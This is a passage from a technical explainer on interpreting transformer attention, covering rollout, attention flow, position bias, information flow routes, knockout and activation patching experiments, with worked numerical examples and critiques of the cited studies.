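$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \\ 0.05 & 0.40 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix}$$

The share of "Bob" at "so" is the last row of $A^2$ times the first column of $A^1$:

$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.40 \times 0.4 + 0.55 \times 0.1 = 0.265$$

Each of the three products corresponds to one route from "Bob" to "so". Information from "Bob" can go directly to "so" in layer 2, pass through "hungry", or go to "so" in layer 1 and stay there. The route through "hungry" contributes most.

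*Attention flow* treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes. For each input token separately, it computes the most that could flow between that token and the position of interest. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and routes that share a pipe share its capacity. For "Bob" at "so", the result is 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.55.

| Token | Weight from "so" in layer 2 | Rollout | Attention flow |
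|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 0.10 | 0.265 | 0.55 |
| hungry | 0.80 | 0.295 | 0.50 |
| so | 0.10 | 0.440 | 0.55 |

In layer 2, "so" gives "hungry" eight times as much weight as "Bob". Rollout gives them nearly equal shares, because the position of "hungry" took in so much from "Bob" in layer 1. Attention flow hardly distinguishes the three tokens, and its values don't add up to 1. It is also far slower than rollout on long texts, because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

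Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The last layer's raw attention weights had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with these changes, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for attention flow. They also tested the methods on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, this time comparing them with *gradients*, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each token's embedding. These correlations were all close to zero, at 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for attention flow.

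Such varied results are unsurprising because both methods use only attention weights. They leave out the value vectors, so a sink that adds nothing to the residual stream still counts as a major source. They also leave out the MLP layers and fix the residual connection's share of the result at half. Their scores are never negative, so they can't show that a token made a prediction less likely.

### The collapse onto the first token

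Both tests used encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would favour the first tokens of a text in a decoder, with its causal mask. The route counts suggest this too. In a three-layer model, 15 routes lead to "so" from "Bob", 10 from "is", 6 from "hungry", 3 from the comma and 1 from "so" itself.

If rollout leaves out the residual connections, the bias becomes extreme. In the example, the last row of $W^2 W^1$ is (0.76, 0.18, 0.06), so "Bob" has about three quarters of the total after only two layers. More layers make the bias worse. The first token can attend only to itself, so a route traced backward from the prediction can't leave the first position once it gets there. Softmax weights are never zero, so every layer sends more of the total to that position. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and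 colleagues, 2025) proved that the first token's share approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, if the weights stay above some fixed minimum. Real models with dozens of layers don't behave like this, and the paper left the discrepancy as an open problem.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, showed how quickly the collapse happens when every head spreads its attention evenly, roughly as heads do before training. Without residual connections, the influence of a token a fraction $x$ of the way through a long text is, after $L$ layers,

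$$\rho_L(x) = \frac{1}{(L-1)!} \left( \ln \frac{1}{x} \right)^{L-1}$$

According to the formula, every token has the same influence on the last position in a one-layer model, but with five layers about half of all the influence comes from the first 1 percent of the text.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, kept the residual connections in, but let their share differ from layer to layer:

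$$R^l = (1 - \lambda_l)\, I + \lambda_l A^l$$

Here $A^l$ describes how the attention layer moves information between positions, and $\lambda_l$ is that layer's share of the result. Setting $\lambda_l = 1$ gives rollout without residual connections, and $\lambda_l = \tfrac{1}{2}$ gives Abnar and Zuidema's version.

A text of two tokens is enough to see what difference this makes. Suppose that in every layer the second token puts a weight of 0.2 on the first and 0.8 on itself. The share that remains with the second token after $L$ layers is then

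$$\prod_{l=1}^{L} (1 - 0.2\, \lambda_l)$$

After 32 layers, it keeps 0.08 percent if $\lambda_l = 1$, 3 percent if $\lambda_l = \tfrac{1}{2}$, and 72 percent if $\lambda_l = 0.05$. With any fixed $\lambda$ above zero, its share still approaches zero as the number of layers grows. But if the $\lambda_l$ shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, some of the share remains. With $\lambda_l = 1/l^2$, for example, it levels off at about 70 percent. Herasimchyk and colleagues proved more generally that, under certain bounds on the model's matrices, rollout collapses onto the first token if and only if the sum of the $\lambda_l$ is infinite.

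In a real model, they estimate $\lambda_l$ from the sizes of the vectors:

$$\lambda_l = \frac{\lVert X^l \rVert + \lVert \text{Attn}^l \rVert - \lVert X^{l-1} \rVert}{2\, \lVert X^l \rVert}$$

where $X^{l-1}$ is the residual stream before the attention layer adds its output and $X^l$ is the stream afterwards. If the stream has a norm of 10 and the attention layer adds a vector of norm 1 at right angles to it, $\lambda_l$ is about 0.05. Attention that makes small changes to a large residual stream therefore mixes the tokens slowly.

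Herasimchyk and colleagues compared the predictions with gradients in ten models on three collections of text, averaging over many texts of 256 tokens. They measured the error as the average distance, as a fraction of the text's length, that influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one. The error was 0.62 without residual connections, 0.60 with Abnar and Zuidema's fixed half, and 0.09 with the measured values. So rollout only works in a decoder if it includes the residual connection and gives it the right share.

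This explains the missing collapse fairly well, but the theorem alone isn't conclusive. It concerns infinite depth, while the tested models have between 28 and 80 layers, and it doesn't prove that the $\lambda_l$ of a real model would have a finite sum if someone kept adding layers. A finite model avoids collapse if the total amount of mixing stays small enough. The theory also predicts only the average influence of each position, not whether "hungry" mattered in a particular sentence.

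The measured profiles are often U-shaped, with more influence at both ends of the text than in the middle. Chowdhury found this shape in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, with or without rotary embeddings. The causal mask increases the influence of the beginning, and the residual connection increases that of the last token. After training, the profile kept its overall shape but also had sharp spikes, which fell on the boundaries between documents when Chowdhury joined excerpts together. The U shape resembles the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models use information from the middle of a long text less well. Neither paper showed that the influence profile causes this effect.

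### Information flow routes

Rollout gives each token a total influence but doesn't show which routes its information took. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) extracts the part of the network that matters for a single prediction, using the vectors each component adds rather than attention weights alone.

Tracing starts with a graph whose nodes are the residual stream at each position after each attention layer and each MLP layer. A node after an attention layer has incoming edges from its own position and earlier ones, and the edge from its own position includes the residual connection. A node after an MLP layer has two incoming edges, one for the MLP's output and one for the residual connection.

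Every node is thus a sum of vectors, $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$. Ferrando and Voita measure how much each part contributed by how close it is to the whole:

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\left( \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_j \rVert_1,\; 0 \right), \qquad \text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

The norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. In the worked example from the first section, the stream at "so" started as (1, 1) and the head added (0.93, 0.76). The new vector's parts are:

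| Part | Vector | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual connection | (1, 1) | 2.00 | 0.54 |
| From "so" itself | (0.31, 0.62) | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| From "hungry" | (0.62, 0) | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| From "Bob" | (0, 0.14) | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The method extracts the routes from the top down. It starts at the last layer's node for the final position and keeps the incoming edges whose importance is above a threshold. It then does the same at each node these edges come from, until it reaches the embeddings. With a threshold of 0.05, the example would lose the edge from "Bob".

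The measure can go wrong when parts cancel. Suppose a node is (1, 1), the sum of (3, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1). The first two parts are so far from the total that both get an importance of zero. The third gets all the importance, even though the first two together add (1, 0), which is just as large.

Ferrando and Voita tested the method on the task of completing a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. In GPT-2 Small, they found largely the same heads that earlier researchers had found with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another. Their method took 5 seconds for 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method. They also found several heads that are active on nearly every prompt. These heads dropped out when they subtracted the results for similar sentences with three different names.

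The speed also made it possible to study ordinary text. In Llama 2-7B, heads that attend to the previous token were among the most important in their layers. At the first full stop in a text, most layers added almost nothing, and the full stop played a role like the start token's for later positions, even where it only marked the abbreviation in "St. Thomas". One could infer a function word's part of speech fairly accurately from how important each of the model's components was for that word. A classifier trained on such values could therefore recognise a type of word without learning anything about how two clauses relate.

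A later comparison, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), gave much weaker results. It had each method rank a model's connections by importance, then kept only the top-ranked ones and replaced the rest with values from a contrasting prompt. The score is how far the model's behaviour was from the original, averaged over many sizes of the kept part, and 0 is best. The table compares random rankings with information flow routes and with a version of *attribution patching*, which uses gradients to estimate what patching would find.

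| Task | Model | Random | Information flow routes | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Mary and John | Gemma-2 2B | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Mary and John | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Simple multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Hard science questions | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

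Information flow routes beat the random ranking in 8 of the 11 combinations of task and model. The test puts them at a disadvantage because it scores methods on finding what differs between two prompts, while they find everything that contributed, including parts that both prompts need. Still, on one task they did well in GPT-2 Small but worse than chance in two larger models, so the method needs checking before anyone relies on its routes.

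### Attributing through queries and keys

Information flow routes treat the attention weights as given, so they can't show which earlier components made a head attend where it did. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, present a method called UNPACK that also follows the queries and keys. It works backward from the logit of a chosen token:

1. Each component that wrote to the residual stream at the last position receives credit according to how much it raised or lowered that logit.
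2. A head divides its credit among the positions it attended to. A position's share depends on its attention weight and on how far its value points in the relevant direction. An MLP layer divides its credit among its neurons in a similar way.
3. Each position's credit splits into three equal parts, for the query, the key and the value. Each part goes to the earlier components in proportion to what they added to the attention score or to the value. This is like a QK attribution, but with components in place of features.
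4. The last two steps repeat until all the credit has reached the embeddings.

UNPACK gives different results for different predictions. But information flow routes start from the final vector as a whole, so they give "hungry" the same importance for "canteen" as for "bed". Chen and colleagues tested this difference on prompts containing three different names. When they asked what supported the third name as the next word, UNPACK gave that name's own position 23.9 percent of the positive credit, compared with 8.7 percent when they asked about another name. Information flow routes gave it 7.2 percent in both cases.

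UNPACK also recovered known connections in the Mary-and-John task. Earlier patching work had found heads that suppress the repeated name by changing the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output. UNPACK ranked the best of these suppressing heads first among the inputs to the queries, but only tenth among the inputs to the keys. In five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, blocking a component's influence on others generally did more damage when the component had a higher score for that influence. The rank correlations within layers were 0.72 to 0.96.

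The extra work made little difference for ranking whole tokens. Chen and colleagues zeroed the token embeddings in 300 sentences one after another, first from most to least important and then in reverse. They measured how much faster the predicted token lost probability when they started with the most important tokens. The difference was 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.084 for information flow routes and about zero for a random order.

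They also tried dividing a head's credit by attention weight alone. On the Mary-and-John prompts, the first position, a sink, then ranked as the most important in 32 percent of cases, compared with none when the values were included. This suggests how misleading rollout's reliance on weights can be.

UNPACK has its own limitations. Components in the first layer received a lot of credit on every prompt, even when no name was repeated and so there was no task to perform. The researchers could recognise this only by comparing each prompt with a matched control, which isn't available for every task. When they list individual routes, they drop those with little credit to keep the number manageable, so many weak routes in a deep model could go unnoticed. The equal split between query, key and value is also a choice that the model's computation doesn't require.

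Following the keys doesn't capture all of their influence either. In the earlier example about adding numbers, a digit with a zero value vector could draw attention away from an 8 and remove almost all of the head's output. UNPACK would give that digit no credit in this head, because step 2 multiplies its weight by a value of zero. The method can explain why a head attended to the 8, but it misses the token that could have drawn that attention away.

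### Long texts

All these methods need a lot of memory and compute on long texts. For 100,000 tokens, a single attention pattern has 10 billion entries and takes up 20 gigabytes at two bytes each. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) avoids storing full patterns. For each block of queries, its algorithm repeatedly narrows down the keys to find the few blocks with the highest scores, and the model attends only to those blocks. Rosser and colleagues then look for the smallest number of blocks that still lets the model produce the right next two tokens.

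Gemma 3 1B could still find an item planted in a text of up to 20,000 tokens after Rosser and colleagues removed 90 to 96 percent of its attention links. They traced how information travelled from the item to the output by comparing a successful run that kept six blocks per query with a failed run that kept three, and identifying the links that appeared only in the successful run. The resulting maps leave out the residual connections and MLP layers. When the researchers removed more links, the model also began to miss items near the end of texts longer than 8,000 tokens. Later positions have more earlier blocks to choose from, so keeping the same number everywhere removes a larger share of their links.

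## Testing attention by intervening on it

The tracing methods in the last section mostly estimate a token's influence from a single ordinary run. A more direct test is to change the attention and see whether the prediction changes. Researchers were already doing this in 2019, in a dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They worked with an older kind of network, but the dispute shows that the result of such a test depends heavily on how the weights are changed.

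### Is attention an explanation?

Many text classifiers of that time were recurrent networks with a single attention layer. A *bidirectional LSTM* reads a text word by word, once forward and once backward, and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. The attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and an output layer turns the average into a prediction:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t a_t h_t\Big)$$

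Researchers commonly highlighted the words with the largest attention weights and treated them as the reasons for a model's prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether such an explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it shows why the model made its prediction. If it is, they argued, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

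Jain and Wallace tested both conditions on tasks such as judging film reviews, sorting news articles and recognising diagnoses in medical records. On film reviews, the attention weights had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with gradients, and about 0.3 with the effect of deleting each word. On newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, the correlation with gradients was around 0.1. In a simpler model, where each $h_t$ depended on one word alone, that correlation was about 0.65 on both datasets. They suspected that the LSTM caused the low correlations, because each of its vectors can contain information from the whole text, while the weight on a vector is attributed only to the word at its position.

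They then changed the weights of a trained model while keeping the vectors $h_t$ fixed. They shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed a classifier's output by at most 0.01. In one scathing film review, the model gave "waste" a large weight, but weights that favoured "was" produced the same prediction. For many texts, the search found weights that were almost as different from the originals as possible.

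For example, suppose $\theta \cdot h_t$ is −5.0 at "waste" and −4.8 at "was", because the LSTM has already carried the reviewer's opinion from one word to the next. The predicted probability of a positive review is then 0.007 with all the attention weight on "waste" and 0.008 with all of it on "was".

Patient records that indicated diabetes were one exception. Changing the attention weights for these records usually did change the output, probably because a few words in them are decisive.

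In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had cut the weights off from the component that computes them and chosen new ones separately for every text. An average film review has 179 weights and the classifier returns one number, so, unsurprisingly, many sets of weights give nearly the same output. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) similarly objects that the model never produces the alternative weights, so nobody would have relied on them as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

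They also checked whether the classifiers needed learned attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. The F1 score (which combines precision and recall) barely changed on one news dataset, from 0.964 to 0.960, but fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records. They left the two news datasets out of their further tests because a task that doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. Retraining the same model from different random starting points was enough to make the attention weights vary a lot for patients without diabetes.

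Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to imitate the original model's predictions with different attention weights. Jain and Wallace had found weights separately for each text, but these models had to compute them using one set of parameters for all texts. The models reproduced the predictions, though with less extreme weights than Jain and Wallace had found. On film reviews, one model's weights clearly differed from the original's, yet its F1 score of 0.906 was as good.

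To find out whether the different weights were equally meaningful, Wiegreffe and Pinter used them in a simple network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. The network had to combine the words using weights from one of four sources:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
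| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were more useful than those the simple network learned for itself. On film reviews, the weights from the imitating models were worse than equal weights.

The two pairs of researchers were partly using different standards for what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted the weights to identify what was responsible for a prediction and rule out other accounts. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought a *plausible* account could also count, though they agreed that anyone looking for the one faithful account should be cautious. Their results are compatible. The weights contained information about which words mattered, but the prediction often didn't depend on those particular weights.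 It may also matter that most of the tasks had only two possible answers. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training a model to attend differently failed on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

None of this carries over directly to a decoder-only transformer. In the recurrent classifiers, the LSTM had already moved information between words before the attention layer ran, so attention was not the only path between them.

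### Needing a path and needing a pattern

Giving every word the same weight tests whether a model needs weights that fit the particular text, but it leaves all the paths open. Testing whether the model needs a path at all requires closing it. A model could need the path without needing a specific pattern, as in the earlier example of a head whose query matrix is all zeros.

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, made both changes in transformers. For each head, they averaged its attention patterns over many texts and used the average, $C^h$, in place of the pattern for every new input:

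$$C^h = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i=1}^{|D|} A_i^h$$

Here $A_i^h$ is the head's pattern on text $i$ of a collection $D$. They did this in six encoder models (the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa), then trained a classifier on each frozen model's internal states. Replacing every pattern lowered scores on six tasks by an average of 8 percent. Replacing the patterns of only the half of the heads that depended least on the input made almost no difference.

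For comparison, they also let each position in RoBERTa-base attend only to itself, which removes all mixing between positions:

| Task | Original patterns | Average patterns | No mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names of people, places and so on | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 |

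Finding names requires information from other words, but fixed attention weights work nearly as well as weights that adapt to the text. This isn't so surprising, because in about 90 percent of the averaged attention patterns, each token attended mainly to itself or its neighbours, and the words next to a name are often the most informative.

The third task, which is the closest to discourse, gave a different result. Using average patterns lost 0.09 points, while removing all mixing lost 0.15. The score without mixing also overstates what RoBERTa could do on its own, because the added classifier combined information from all positions for whole-sentence tasks. For names and parts of speech, it used only one position at a time.

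The 8 percent figure is probably too low for decoders. Hassid and colleagues retrained the classifier after changing the patterns, whereas a decoder's unembedding matrix would be applied to the altered states without retraining. In tasks with two sentences, they also moved the separator to the same position in every input, so a fixed pattern could always mark the boundary, but in running text a clause can start anywhere. The damage was greater on filling in masked words, the task most of these models were first trained for. Hassid and colleagues think this is because the models are specialised for that task, not because it needs more attention, but a decoder is just as specialised for predicting the next token.

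Even among the encoders, models that were better to begin with lost more. This suggests better models make more use of patterns that fit the input, though six models is a small sample.

### Attention knockout

An *attention knockout* closes chosen paths in a model that is otherwise left alone. It sets the scores of selected attention edges to minus infinity before the softmax, in some or all heads and layers, and measures how the output changes. The softmax then gives those edges a weight of zero and shares out what they had among the remaining positions. If only the edge from $i$ to $j$ is blocked, every other weight becomes

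$$a'_{im} = \frac{a_{im}}{1 - a_{ij}}$$

In the worked example from the first section, "so" had weights of 0.07 on "Bob", 0.62 on "hungry" and 0.31 on itself. Blocking "hungry" raises the other two weights to 0.20 and 0.80, and the head's output changes from (0.93, 0.76) to (0.80, 2.00). "Hungry" had contributed (0.62, 0), so the second component more than doubles only because the other two tokens now have larger weights. A knockout therefore measures the combined effect of losing one token's contribution and increasing the others'.

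Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, avoided this by multiplying individual attention weights after the softmax and leaving the rest unchanged. In the example, multiplying the weight on "hungry" by zero would give (0.31, 0.76), which removes exactly what the word had contributed. The word could still slightly affect the result, because its score is still included in the softmax's denominator.

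Knockout became a standard tool through research on how models recall facts. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They took about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly and about as many for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter decoder. Then they blocked the last position from attending to the subject (here "Beats Music") in nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

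Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest effect in earlier layers. So the last position seems to receive information about the relation first and the subject afterwards. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeats the experiment with prompts in English and other languages, and finds that both kinds of information reach the last position mainly in layers 10 to 20.

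Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, used knockout to explain why decoders answer multiple-choice questions about a passage better when the passage comes first. In 21 models with up to 9 billion parameters, average accuracy was 69.3 percent with the passage first and 54.5 percent with it last. When the passage comes last, the causal mask prevents the answer options from attending to it. Ok and Lee imposed the same restriction with the passage first by blocking attention from the options to the passage, and accuracy fell to 42.5 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

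This is strong evidence that the models use those edges. It is less clear why the knockout did more damage than putting the passage last. With the passage last, its tokens can attend to the options, so the model can still compare the two at those positions, but the knockout prevents this. Some of the extra damage may also come from the disruption itself.

Researchers block other edges for comparison, to rule out that any disruption would have the same effect. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) recommends controls that block different kinds of edges in the same layers. Floro and Benedetto used several controls in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026). For example, they asked models whether a festival should invite a Chinese or a Caucasian American presenter to speak on Feng Shui, or whether either would do. A model is more likely to choose one person when one of the two has a cultural connection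 to the topic.

Floro and Benedetto trained a probe on attention patterns to distinguish prompts with such a connection from prompts without one, and the probe identified two or three heads per model. They then blocked these heads' edges from the connected person to the topic, which reduced the connection's effect on the answer by 9 to 23 percent in eight models. Blocking the edges from the other person to the topic didn't significantly reduce the effect in any model. None of 400 random selections of heads from the same layers reduced the effect by nearly as much.

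The same two steps, a probe and then a knockout, would suit the study of discourse relations. In this case the probe found edges that the models do use, but more than three quarters of the effect remained after the knockout removed them. An attention pattern can therefore be very informative about a relation while carrying only a small part of its influence.

### Activation patching

A knockout shows that something important came through an edge, but not what it was. *Activation patching* can often identify it. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies an internal value from the first run into the second, and observes how the second run's output changes. The value can be a whole residual stream vector, one head's output, or just a head's queries, keys or values.

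Ok and Lee took the vectors at the answer options from a run with the passage first and copied them into a run with the passage last. Average accuracy rose from 54.5 to 60.5 percent, closing about 40 percent of the gap between the two orders. So when the options can attend to the passage, their vectors must contain some useful information from it.

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, copied a vector from one run of a model into a second run, using pairs of inputs designed so that the answer would show what the vector contained. They studied the decoder of Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes text together with images. Each image showed a row of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and the question was, for instance, which letter is inside the star. The two runs had different images and different questions. If the copied vector contained the letter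 itself, the model should answer in the second run with the first run's letter. If it contained the location of the correct panel, the model should answer with the letter at that location in the second image.

They copied the vector at the colon, where the model gives its answer, from one run into another. Copying it at layers up to 20 almost never changed the answer. At layers 23 to 29, the copy made the model read the location from the other run, but in its own image. From layer 30 on, the model nearly always gave the other run's letter. The vector therefore held a location before it held an answer.

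Patching can also separate the QK circuit from the OV circuit. Gandikota and colleagues replaced only the queries of eight heads, at the word for the shape, with those from the first run. In 81 percent of cases, the model then looked for the first run's shape in the second run's image. When they instead gave eight heads the image's keys from the first run, the model usually looked for the second run's shape but located it in the first run's image. Both interventions test where the heads attend separately from what they copy, which a knockout can't do.

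### Other routes for the same information

If blocking attention from "so" to "hungry" in every layer hardly changes the prediction, the model may still be using "hungry" through a relay position such as the comma. This *relay leakage* makes the direct edge look less important than the information it usually carries.

Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) point out this limitation in their own knockouts in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*. They also used Qwen3-VL-8B, with yes-or-no questions about images. When the question came after the image, blocking the answer position from attending to the question in all 36 layers lowered accuracy by only 0.056, from 0.588. Blocking attention to a random piece of text of the same length lowered it by 0.008, so the direct edges mattered. But the tokens between the question and the answer had already attended to the question and could pass its content on.

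When the question came first, blocking attention to the image lowered accuracy by 0.096, and blocking everything after the question lowered it by 0.204. The difference is about what we would expect if the later tokens had been relaying information from the image, but the wider block also removed other things the model might need.

The only sure way to stop relays is to block attention to "hungry" from all later positions in every layer. The induction in the second section proves that no information from that word can then reach the prediction. But this changes the states at all later positions, so more of the damage may be unrelated to hunger.

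### Heads that compensate

Other parts of the model sometimes make up for what a knockout removes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and could therefore train the network to compensate.

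*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the effect for single heads. A head's *direct effect* is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct token without passing through later layers. If nothing else changed, disabling the head would lower the logit by exactly that amount:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = -\text{DE}_{\text{head}} + \text{self-repair}$$

If a head adds 2 to the logit of "canteen" and disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.5, later components have made up for the other 1.5. This happens for many heads in the later layers of the tested models, though the compensation is usually incomplete. A small drop after disabling a head can therefore mean either that the head was unimportant or that it was important but had a backup. Qwen3.5-9B had such a backup in Zeng and colleagues' lookup task.

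Researchers can detect compensation by recording how the other heads' outputs change during the knockout. Blocking several heads together can also help, since a backup head can't compensate if it is blocked too.

### States that never occur naturally

Relays and compensation make a path look less important than it is, but disruption can make it look more important. For example, blocking a no-op sink forces a dormant head to add a vector that may be unlike any that later layers received in training. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025), which applies the method to recurrent models, acknowledges that a knockout puts the model in an unnatural state, which could itself change the output. The paper offers some reassurance by noting that the changes were limited to particular layers and tokens.

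Patching has the same problem even though it copies real values, because their combination with the rest of the run may be new. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention produce states outside a model's normal range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but a serious problem if the intervention activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use and still produces the predicted output.

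For example, suppose a neuron adds to the logit of "canteen" only when two signals sum to more than 1.5. In ordinary text, one signal or the other is 1, but never both. If patching copies the first signal into a run that already has the second, the sum is 2 and the model predicts "canteen". The experimenter would conclude that the first signal normally produces this prediction, even though the neuron is never active on ordinary text.

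According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), such cases are hard to recognise because nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeeded for the right reason. Controls with random heads or random text show that an effect is specific, but the effect can still come through an unnatural pathway. The conclusion is safer when a knockout and a patch agree and the change grows steadily with the strength of the intervention. Floro and Benedetto tested for steady growth by scaling the contribution of their edges up and down. The effect grew more or less steadily in most of their models, but in both versions of Llama it dropped sharply when they tripled the contribution.

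### Raising attention to function words

An intervention can also add attention. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation serve as relays for information from nearby text. If so, a model might use its context better when it attends to them more. They added a constant $\delta$ to the score of every such token, in all heads and layers:

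$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \delta \quad \text{if token } j \text{ is a function word or punctuation mark}$$

At the highest setting, $\delta = 2$, this multiplies the ratio of a function word's weight to any other token's weight by $e^2$, or about 7.4, if the states are otherwise the same. The measured increase was much smaller. Five tokens back, average attention to function words rose by 16 percent in OPT-1.3B and by 24 percent in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Function words compete with each other for attention, which limits how much they can gain together.

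The models hardly benefited. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance, and LLaMA-3.2-3B seemed to get worse. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but lost up to 1.5 at longer ones, so its net change was about zero. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through the information in their vectors rather than through the amount of attention they receive.

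That goes further than the evidence. The largest of these models has 3.2 billion parameters, and both LLaMA results come from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90, where the bias may have shifted attention less. The intervention also raised attention in every head, which could easily do no good if only a few heads benefit from attending to prepositions. And a model may already give function words as much attention as is useful. A knockout would better test whether the model needs that attention.

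Another of their experiments does suggest that the vectors matter. Inserting commas where clause boundaries were likely hurt GPT-2's predictions less than inserting random words. At 80 tokens away, the probability of the right word fell by 0.007 with the commas and by 0.029 with the random words. But the random words also went into random places, so the location could explain part of the difference.

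Dangal and Shakya also argue that the decline of attention with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts. They compared two models of similar size on a test with a target name and three distractors. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first in 84 percent of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5 percent. Attention had fallen by 82 percent in OPT and by 90 percent in LLaMA, so the model that kept more attention also ranked the right name first more often. This contradicts their claim that the result is the opposite of what the decline would predict. Both models did better at longer distances, where attention was weaker, which supports their view better, although the spacing between the facts also changed.

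Dangal and Shakya's attention measurements contained a sampling artifact. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, average attention at a distance of 95 tokens was 87 percent lower than at 5 tokens, but at exactly 100 it was 3.7 times as high as at 5. Because of how they sampled positions, the token 100 places back was sometimes the first token of the text, which is an attention sink. A few such cases can distort an average. If a sink receives a weight of 0.5 and an ordinary token at that distance receives 0.002, hitting the sink in one sample out of twenty raises the average to 0.027, more than 13 times the ordinary value. Dangal and Shakya noticed the jump and excluded that distance.

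## What is stored and computed outside attention layers

Knocking out an attention edge can show that a prediction depended on it, but much of what a model stores and computes never appears in its attention weights. It can be outside attention in three senses.

First, training stores knowledge in the model's weights, which can encode that a result usually follows "so" or that hungry people look for food. This knowledge is the same for every text. Some of it is in the attention layers' own matrices, so "outside attention" here means outside the attention pattern.

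Second, an MLP layer can compute something new from the vector at one position. If a head has moved the information that Bob is hungry to the position of "so", the MLP layer there can combine it with the expectation of a result and raise the logits of words about food.

Third, the residual stream carries information between layers. If a head in layer 10 copies information from "hungry" to "so", that information can still be there in layer 20, even if no head attends to "hungry" again.

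None of this moves information between positions. The weights may link hunger with food, but the model can't apply that link to Bob until it has the information that he is hungry. Apart from the exceptions in some newer architectures, only attention can bring that information from another position.

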